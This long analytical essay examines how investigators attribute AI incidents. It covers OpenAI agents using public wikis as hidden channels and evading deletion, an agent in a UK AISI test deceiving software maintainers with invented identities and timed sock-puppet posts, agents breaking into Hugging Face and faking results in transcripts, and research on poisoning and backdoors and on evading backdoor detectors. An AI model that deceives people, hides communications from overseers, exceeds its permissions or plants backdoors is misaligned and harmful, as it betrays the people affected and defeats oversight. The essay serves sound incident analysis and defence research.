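People who come across agents pursuing a task do not always suspect an attack. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes one such case. On 24 May 2026, agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, one of them observed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents started making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return in early July.

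The researchers who uncovered the activity think OpenAI had set the agents hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post on it. The agents were working against a time limit and found they could leave answers for one another on old wikis. Some of their messages sounded far more sinister. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports that agents discussed how to evade detection and hide their connections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the messages, compared them to an "underground network". Another academic, Lukasz Olejnik, said attempts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

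The moderator mistook the source of the links for spammers, but spam was a sensible first explanation for piles of links on a neglected wiki, and it led to a proportionate response, which was deleting the pages. There is no sign that anyone running the site suspected a foreign government.

The true source became known only because outsiders looked for it. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the Nightingale collective searched the internet for traces of agents, and in late August it found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. The speed of the edits pointed to software, and the narrow technical questions resembled those that AI companies use to train and test models. About half of the account names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested OpenAI. Server logs led to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

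Some of these clues are weak, since anyone can choose an account name and many companies rent machines from Azure. The group also found that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. That is better evidence, because a prankster unconnected to OpenAI would not normally stop editing when the company visited the site. But it was circumstantial until OpenAI confirmed the incident, which it did only after Reuters had published the story. The company described the incident as misalignment, its term for a system failing to follow human intentions.

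Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers, once they knew what to look for, found one site after another. They looked for text identical to what was left on the German wiki, matched usernames, and searched for the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that investigators' counts differed but all exceeded ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008 and link-shortening services at two universities. Satter and Seetharaman judge that the conduct fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, since they had permission to use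 the web and did not need to escape a sandbox.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it said it had found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents: edits to its wikis, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to its Wikidata service. The edits were on sandbox pages, which Wikipedia provides for practice, and appear to have begun on 12 May, a day after agents made their first test edits on another wiki. The foundation found this activity because it was looking for OpenAI's agents. Otherwise, practice edits and automated queries would have given it little reason to suspect an AI company or a state.

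Agents have also used at least one government website without permission. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, reported in October that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's site. Officials did not process the applications.

These cases count against the simple argument that AI failures invite accusations of hostility. Site owners mistook purposeful conduct for spam or did not notice it. The three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not detected the intrusions, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. People can mistake an accident for an attack only if they notice it and consider the target worth attacking. Both conditions held in the Hugging Face case. DseWiki's moderator did notice the edits, but a dormant wiki for programmers is an unlikely target for a hostile state.

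### The agent that deceived a maintainer

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well agents could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

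The worst case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The agent searched for terms related to its challenge, found a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code and tried to persuade the volunteers who maintain the project to accept it. It emailed them under invented identities and opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. Its summarised reasoning, which Willison reproduces, shows it planning to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the support would look independent.

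A maintainer recognised the attempted deception and refused the code. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the agent then edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. AISI learned of this on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a research system, and contained the activity within about an hour.

To the maintainers, this was a deliberate attempt to plant malware, and they were right to treat it as one. What appeared to be several people had worked together, researched their target and covered their tracks. Such evidence would once have pointed strongly to an organised group. But AISI had asked the agent only to solve a challenge. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the institute acknowledged that it had not explicitly told its agents what not to do on the internet, and listed this among five possible contributing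 factors.

AISI is unsure how far the agent recognised that the people were real. AISI had only the developer's summaries of the model's reasoning, which it cautions may be less faithful than the original, so even though it ran the agent, it could not fully establish what the deception was for. The maintainers had no access to the reasoning. They could have learned from the posts and emails that someone or something was lying to them, but not that a government laboratory was running a test.

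### Can investigators recognise an agent by its mistakes?

One objection is that agents leave distinctive traces, so investigators who can tell an agent from a human hacker may not be misled by the resemblance.

The best evidence for the objection is the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security. It draws on a first-hand account that Hugging Face's responders gave at a meeting of nearly 700 security chiefs. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes what the responders noticed. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, and followed clever moves with malformed and pointless commands. They left encryption keys behind, along with thousands of lines of hallucinated (made-up) text in the logs. They took partial answers to a different test, CyberGym,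 instead of those to ExploitGym. They also passed commands through Hugging Face's own infrastructure, which the post-mortem's editors believed no human would choose to do.

These signs were useful at the time, because Hugging Face had publicly identified the intruder as an automated agent system five days before OpenAI came forward. But they all come from one incident involving two models, and some look weaker on closer inspection.

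The supposedly wrong data is the clearest example. Wijk and colleagues traced the search for Hugging Face credentials to an agent that, on 9 July, had spotted a restricted CyberGym dataset on the site and thought it might be useful. If the agents mainly wanted clues about scoring, records from a related test were reasonable to take, and the apparent mistake came partly from the investigators misunderstanding what the agents wanted.

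Duplicated work may not remain a useful clue for long. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* lists two likely causes, parallel agents failing to coordinate and agents losing track of earlier work. The agents were already addressing the coordination problem. Their coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and within four days the board had conventions for claiming a job, putting one on hold and vetoing another agent's plan, as well as personal mailboxes and signed messages. Coordination still broke down at times, but if agents can improve this much during a single incident, investigators should not count on seeing the same confusion in the next generation of models.

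Gibberish in the logs will probably not last any longer as a mark. The post-mortem attributes it to faults in the software around the model or in the way the model was running, which developers have good reason to fix. Its editors also warn that the marks may disappear as models improve or when experienced people direct them. High speed helped expose the agents on the German wiki, but an agent with a reason to go slowly can easily hide it. The AISI agent planned a delay of a few minutes for that purpose. No source reliably estimates how long any of these marks will last, but the clumsiest ones could plausibly disappear within a model generation or two.

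Even a permanent mark would show only that an agent had acted, which is the second of the five questions in an investigation, and not whether anyone had ordered the harm. A hostile operator's agents may repeat themselves and garble commands just as a careless laboratory's do.

Extending the earlier example, again with invented figures, shows how little the marks may help. The probability of attack starts at 36 per cent, and the marks are assumed to appear in 80 per cent of intrusions by agents and 2 per cent of those by humans. If agents carry out half of all attacks of this kind, finding the marks lowers the probability of attack to about 22 per cent, because it makes a human attacker unlikely. If agents carry out nine attacks in ten, the probability falls only to about 33 per cent. The marks therefore become weaker evidence of an accident as more attackers use agents.

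Traces of the task, such as the choice of test-related files at Hugging Face, can be more informative. A hostile operator has little reason to send agents to find statistics on cancer in Iowa. But these traces help only if investigators recognise them. At Hugging Face, the agents had scattered harmless code from hacking exercises around the network, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Where responders could not tell the two apart, they assumed the code was a rootkit and rebuilt the system, eventually rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure.

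## Why inspecting a model may not show whether a fault was planted

The code that the July agents left across Hugging Face's network was hard to classify quickly, but an analyst with enough time could have read it line by line and worked out what it did. Nobody can read the models that wrote it in the same way. Investigators who suspect tampering may therefore find a fault in a model and still be unable to tell whether anyone put it there.

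### Reading a program and reading a model

Malware consists of instructions, and a patient analyst can follow them even if the code is disguised, because the computer still has to carry out definite steps. Kaspersky's researchers could identify the component of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files, and Stuxnet's analysts found the settings of an Iranian centrifuge written into the program.

A language model runs on ordinary code too, but its behaviour comes mostly from its billions of parameters, also called weights. Each behaviour depends on many of these numbers, and each number contributes to many behaviours, so there may be no line that an analyst can identify as malicious or mistaken. Models are opaque in the sense that even someone with full access to one has difficulty explaining why it behaved as it did.

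In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors in small models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. In these models, the trigger was a short phrase that made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar found parameters whose changes were connected with the phrase and restored all of them to their original values. The backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time, so the model did not need those changes to carry it out, even though they were a trace of it.

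Researchers at Inria, a French computing institute, found a similar gap in models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the phrase could be detected almost perfectly from some internal patterns, but those patterns did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the switch, so models are not completely opaque. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an investigator usually does not.

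### Three explanations for the same fault

Suppose an investigator finds that a model does something harmful whenever a certain subject comes up. Somebody with control of the model may have planted a backdoor. An outsider may have poisoned the training data by slipping in documents that teach the behaviour, without the developer noticing. Or the behaviour may have arisen by accident during training.

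In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents research towards a practical scanner for backdoored models, Microsoft writes that either malicious activity or "benign failures" could produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The kind of trigger does not establish which is the cause. An odd phrase that nobody would type by chance suggests planning, but *Lethe* (2025) describes planted backdoors that respond to a topic or a style of writing. A model could also learn to react to a topic from biased training data.

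### DeepSeek-R1 and customers in Tibet

The three explanations are hard to separate in the case of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In November 2025, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reported that the model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

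CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model they tested, and had another language model score the security of the answers. They used DeepSeek's downloadable model rather than its app, so no outside filter could have affected the results.

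Without any trigger words, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. The model gave 250 answers for each description, so 68 programs were vulnerable in the Tibet case, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate.

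That is not a large difference. With 120 descriptions to compare against a neutral baseline, chance alone would make about three look significantly worse at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The scoring model also agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable in only 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers. But CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. In a follow-up, it repeatedly asked for a web application with a prompt full of sensitive terms, and every version had severe flaws. One left the administrators' page open to anybody. Versions of a football fan club's website had much milder flaws. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

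CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its models to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code may be an accidental effect of training that DeepSeek may have added to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that association may have spilled over into the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

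The pattern fits that explanation better than sabotage. Backdoors that researchers plant often work nearly every time, whereas DeepSeek-R1 wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan control system in almost three cases out of four. But a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect because it could pass for an accident. The model's parameters might look much the same either way. Records of how DeepSeek chose its training data would be far more useful, but CrowdStrike did not have them.

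The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases. This behaviour is more likely to be one that DeepSeek wanted, or at least could have foreseen. CrowdStrike called it an "intrinsic kill switch", which suggests that somebody installed a control to shut a system down.

Bushell-Embling (2025) used the phrase in a headline, *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*. Mitchell (2025), in *Chinese AI coding tool deepens security risk on sensitive triggers*, led with the model's nationality and described a new type of supply chain risk. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reported that half of politically sensitive prompts led to a refusal, but CrowdStrike's figure was 45 per cent and covered only prompts about Falun Gong. Other coverage was less suggestive of sabotage. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek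 and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compared the Chinese model with an American one and treated both as politically biased. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI incident register entry published before the full study, classed the case as an incident because faulty code could cause harm, a criterion that does not depend on intent.

A reader who remembered only "Chinese", "killswitch" and "insecure code" from these headlines could easily take the flaws for sabotage, which CrowdStrike itself considered unlikely. The headlines are not misattribution, though, because none of them accuses the Chinese government of planting the flaws.

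### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

It used to seem impractical for an outsider to poison a large model, because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text. For a large model, even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a test of that assumption.

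Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. If the attack succeeded, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

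A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a model to a particular use. There, the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

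The small number makes attribution harder because a state, a criminal, an activist or a student could write 250 web pages. With Stuxnet, investigators could reason that few governments, let alone private groups, were capable of building it. The developer of a poisoned model might also be the victim. If a Chinese model turned out to contain a simple backdoor, its nationality would be much weaker evidence of who wrote the poisoned documents than of who trained the model. Tests of which model descends from which might show where the backdoor entered, but not who planted it.

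The trigger might not identify the attacker either, since the attacker chooses it. Somebody who wanted to discredit DeepSeek could, in principle, try to poison its training data so that its models wrote bad code for Tibetan customers. This false flag might take less effort than forging the header in Olympic Destroyer. An analyst may not even recover the attacker's wording. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers in backdoored models.

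Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is a crude behaviour, and did not test whether subtler sabotage would take more documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that turns a raw model into a product. When they continued training some models on clean text, a backdoor that changed the output language gradually weakened. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the developer's training data. A dependable backdoor for sabotaging code in a finished product would therefore still point to somebody with skill or good access, though not necessarily to a government.

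*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that backdoors can persist through safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, persistence was more likely in large models, but the backdoors were added after the models' initial training. The paper is therefore only indirect evidence about poisoned web pages.

### Backdoor detectors and their error rates

If inspection could reliably find planted backdoors, a clean result would at least make sabotage less likely. Microsoft made progress on this with a scanning method described in research it published in February 2026. Backdoored models tend to memorise the documents that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to generate text, looks for recurring fragments that might be triggers, and tries them out. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also checks whether the model's output becomes much less random, which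 happens when a trigger is real.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them output a fixed text, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are encouraging, but zero false alarms on 13 models is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as about 20 per cent. On a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

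The scanner was built to find fixed phrases, and a topic is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 pieces of text, as Microsoft's method does. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter book title, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. A reaction to the subject of Tibet would presumably be hard to find for the same reason.

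Khilar's method, published in November 2026, compares a suspect model's parameters with those of the trusted model it was built from, without running the suspect model. It checks whether the changes act unusually strongly on any one of the tens of thousands of word fragments in the model's vocabulary, using a handful of clean models to establish how much variation is normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked fragment belonged to the real trigger, and in a separate test a refined version of the method flagged none of six clean models. But the models were small and the task was artificial. When Khilar played an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it, detection fell to zero and the backdoor worked as well as before.

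Some backdoors may be undetectable by any practical test. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the parameters directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Khilar points out that these proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the training data. A clean scan therefore gives investigators the least reassurance about the developer, who has the most control over the parameters.

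Auditors can also question a model without knowing what kind of fault to expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. They then gave an AI agent ten guesses to identify each model's hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did less well than the best questioning tools, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

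Even a detector with a high detection rate would leave the question of intent open. Developers test detectors by comparing deliberately backdoored models with ordinary clean ones. The hard case for an investigator is a model that nobody tampered with but that has learned to behave badly on some topic, and a false-positive rate measured on well-behaved models is little evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag such a model. Even ordinary behavior can occasionally look like a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and checks for signs of a backdoor. The method raised false alarms in only 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models, but both came from ordinary drift in a Llama model's conversation.

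### What an agent's written reasoning can show

Many models now work through a problem in writing before they act, and the developer can record this text, called a chain of thought. It can contain a motive in plain words, which no analyst can get from the model's parameters.

The METR and Redwood Research review of the July incident shows how valuable agents' unedited reasoning can be. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. They sampled 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour for joining. In 97 cases, the reasoning showed an interest in the test's scoring program. That interest was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, while roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. In a smaller sample, the reviewers found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its assignment.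 "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

This is good evidence that the agents had no spying mission. The instructions OpenAI gave them are better evidence of its intentions. According to the reviewers, OpenAI used these instructions to set ExploitGym tasks and tell each agent to use one specified vulnerability, warning that it would fail if it used any other approach. An outside investigator with both the instructions and the reasoning could have ruled out most theories of a deliberate attack fairly quickly, but Hugging Face had neither.

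The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, contained false results. Agents had inserted these by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but the reviewers could not rule out better-hidden ones. A search for agents that had doctored their reasoning found none. The reviewers suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the agents had little reason to think anyone would score it. Agents that expected investigators to read their reasoning might be more careful about what they wrote.

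The reviewers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

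Even a complete and honestly recorded chain of thought may leave out what determined a model's behaviour. CrowdStrike found, for example, that on some requests from Falun Gong, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that the group was sensitive, decided to focus on the technical problem and planned the code in detail, but then refused to help. Someone who read only the reasoning would have expected it to comply.

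Researchers could run experiments on a model to help check its own account of its behaviour. If an agent seems to attack because its task is impossible, they can give it a task it can complete and see whether it stops. The July reviewers could not do this with the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

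Developers can sometimes use training records to explain a behaviour that they cannot explain from a model's parameters. After the incident, OpenAI searched records of past training runs for the origin of the agents' message boards. It had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels, which training then reinforced. This account of an emergent behaviour is plausible, and OpenAI reached it without decoding the models' parameters. But only OpenAI could do the search, and the outside review did not cover how the behaviour had arisen. Even a developer with access to the records may not find the cause. According to ABC News, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misconduct.

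A hostile operator could also lie to an agent, whose reasoning reflects what it believes. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations after the company had mistakenly told them that they were in a simulation. An intelligence service could tell its agents the same thing on purpose. Their reasoning might then be full of remarks about tests and scores, much like that of the July agents, and not mention espionage. To tell a deliberate lie from a mistake, investigators would need to know who wrote the instructions and why, and have copies of the logs that the operator could not have altered.

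## Foreign components and models of uncertain origin

An investigator who cannot tell whether somebody planted a fault in a model may instead ask who made the model, which seems easier to answer. But many AI products were built by companies in several countries.

### One coding tool, layer by layer

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its coding agent, and advertised its "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by intercepting Cursor's network traffic and finding the model's identifier in a request. Cursor then confirmed it. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor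 was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model openly and describes most of the other layers:

| Layer | What went into Composer 2 | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters | Moonshot AI, China |
| Further training | More training on code, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Cursor, United States |
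| Data | General training data, then a mix of mostly code | Moonshot for the base model, Cursor for the rest |
| Agent software | Tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web | Cursor, United States |
| Training software | DeepEP, a library that moves data between chips | DeepSeek, China |
| Hosting | Clusters in the United States and Europe that ran the model during reinforcement learning | Fireworks AI, United States |
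| Chips | Nvidia B300 | Designed in the United States, mostly manufactured in Taiwan |

Like phones and cars, AI products can contain parts from many countries, but the parts combine differently. A software library normally stays a separate file inside a product, and an analyst can recognise it by its hash. But Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all the parameters of Moonshot's model, so the original file's hash no longer matches, and no analyst could separate Moonshot's work from Cursor's in the finished model.

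The base model's share of the computing power that went into a system is a poor measure of how much it shaped the system's behaviour. A Cursor executive put the base model's share of the computing power for Composer 2 at about a quarter, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Kimi K2.5 scored 36 per cent on Cursor's own benchmark and Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent, so the later training changed a great deal. An investigator could not tell from the computing share or the benchmark scores which company's training had produced a particular fault.

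A product can also keep its name while the origin of its underlying model changes. SpaceX obtained the right to acquire Cursor in April and has since bought it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor was already training new models from scratch by April. Investigators would need to know which version was running on the day of an incident.

### A Chinese model does not mean a Chinese operator

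Suppose that on the day of the launch, a customer's Composer 2 agent had broken into an American power company. Investigators who seized the customer's computer might have found the same identifier that Fynn found and concluded that the attack used an undisclosed Chinese model. They could easily have mistaken the lack of disclosure for a hostile operator's attempt to hide something. But the identifier would have shown only which software acted. Every Composer 2 customer was using a model of Chinese descent, and probably few of them knew it.

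In the Hugging Face intrusion, the nationality of the models would have misled anyone who relied on it. American models broke in, and a Chinese model helped the victim work out what they had done. Hugging Face's analysts first tried to read the logs with leading models available only through commercial services. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

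Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that officials should stop sorting models into good and bad by country. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but points out that a US ban on them would have denied Hugging Face the tool it used. Hugging Face could still have used an American open-weight model, but probably a weaker one. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking tasks as of June 2026, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

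The episode is also evidence against the idea that a foreign component automatically attracts blame. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported on the intrusion on 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. The headline mentioned a Chinese model and the attacker was unknown, but Forlini did not hint that the attacker was Chinese. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still assumed that somebody had launched the attack. He told her that the company had caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop".

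How far a model's nationality should shift suspicion depends on who else uses such models, and a great many people do. CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of them, V3.1, received 97.5 million queries through one service, OpenRouter, in its first four weeks.

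Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese state operators are behind one in ten of the AI-agent intrusions that investigators see, and 60 per cent of those operators' agents run on Chinese models. If only 2 per cent of everyone else's agents run on Chinese models, the likelihood ratio is 30, and finding a Chinese model raises the probability of a Chinese state operator from 10 to about 77 per cent. If 40 per cent do, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 14 per cent. Chinese operators have also used Claude, an American model, for real attacks, which further weakens the link between a model's origin and its operator's.

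### Weak safeguards and sabotage

Investigators can also mistake a real defect in a foreign part for a deliberate one. The US government's assessments of Chinese models contain many findings that could easily be read this way.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested for agent hijacking, in which someone tries to divert an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered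 8 per cent.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He develops open models and so has an interest in the matter, but his distinction is sound. CAISI measured how easily outsiders can misuse DeepSeek's models. This is a real risk to customers, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek or Beijing wanted the models to be easy to misuse.

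A weakness of this kind makes the model's country of origin a worse clue to the attacker's identity. If a DeepSeek agent emails a company's passwords to a stranger, somebody may well have hijacked it, and that person could be in any country.

Chinese models also differ from one another. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

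The same kind of failure can look different when the model is foreign. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, had escaped from an outside group's test environment and reached the open internet (Khanna, 2026). He asked how the Commerce Department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. His letter does not mention that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test a month earlier and broken into a company.

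Khanna did not accuse Moonshot or Beijing of intending the escape, so this is not misattribution. He quoted a researcher who blamed a model that pursues goals "by any means necessary" and lacks guardrails, which would describe the July agents equally well. The joint British and American tests also give good support to part of his concern. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, but Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model.

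### Why a model's ancestry is hard to trace

People can copy an open-weight model without leaving a record, then fine-tune it, prune it by removing some of its parameters, or merge it with other models by combining their parameters. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls these "laundering operations" because they can disguise a stolen model. Developers also use them for ordinary reasons.

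Distillation makes a model's origin even harder to trace, because a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers without copying any of its parameters. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The Llama-based models started with an American company's parameters, which a Chinese company retrained on its own model's answers, so calling them either Chinese or American would leave out part of their history.

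A model asked about its origin gives whatever name its training or instructions have made likely, so its answer does not establish where it came from. A model trained on another model's answers may give the other model's name, and an operator can write any name into the hidden instructions.

Comparing behaviour is more promising, but a resemblance can have several causes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 prompts and recorded the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that each model rated most likely to come next. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, fine-tuned models paired with their base averaged 0.39, and models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the last two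 figures became 0.33 and 0.35, which are practically the same. Each rests on only three pairs, though comparisons with models from other organisations pointed the same way. Two models can therefore look as if one was fine-tuned from the other because their developers used the same data.

Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base models of five DeepSeek distillations from 33 candidates. The true base came first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative from the same developer. This would often be enough to identify the company behind the base model, provided that its models were among the candidates. When the researchers removed the true base and its closest relatives, the method still ranked some model first, usually by a margin of less than 1 per cent, so an investigator who looked only at the ranking would have named the wrong base.

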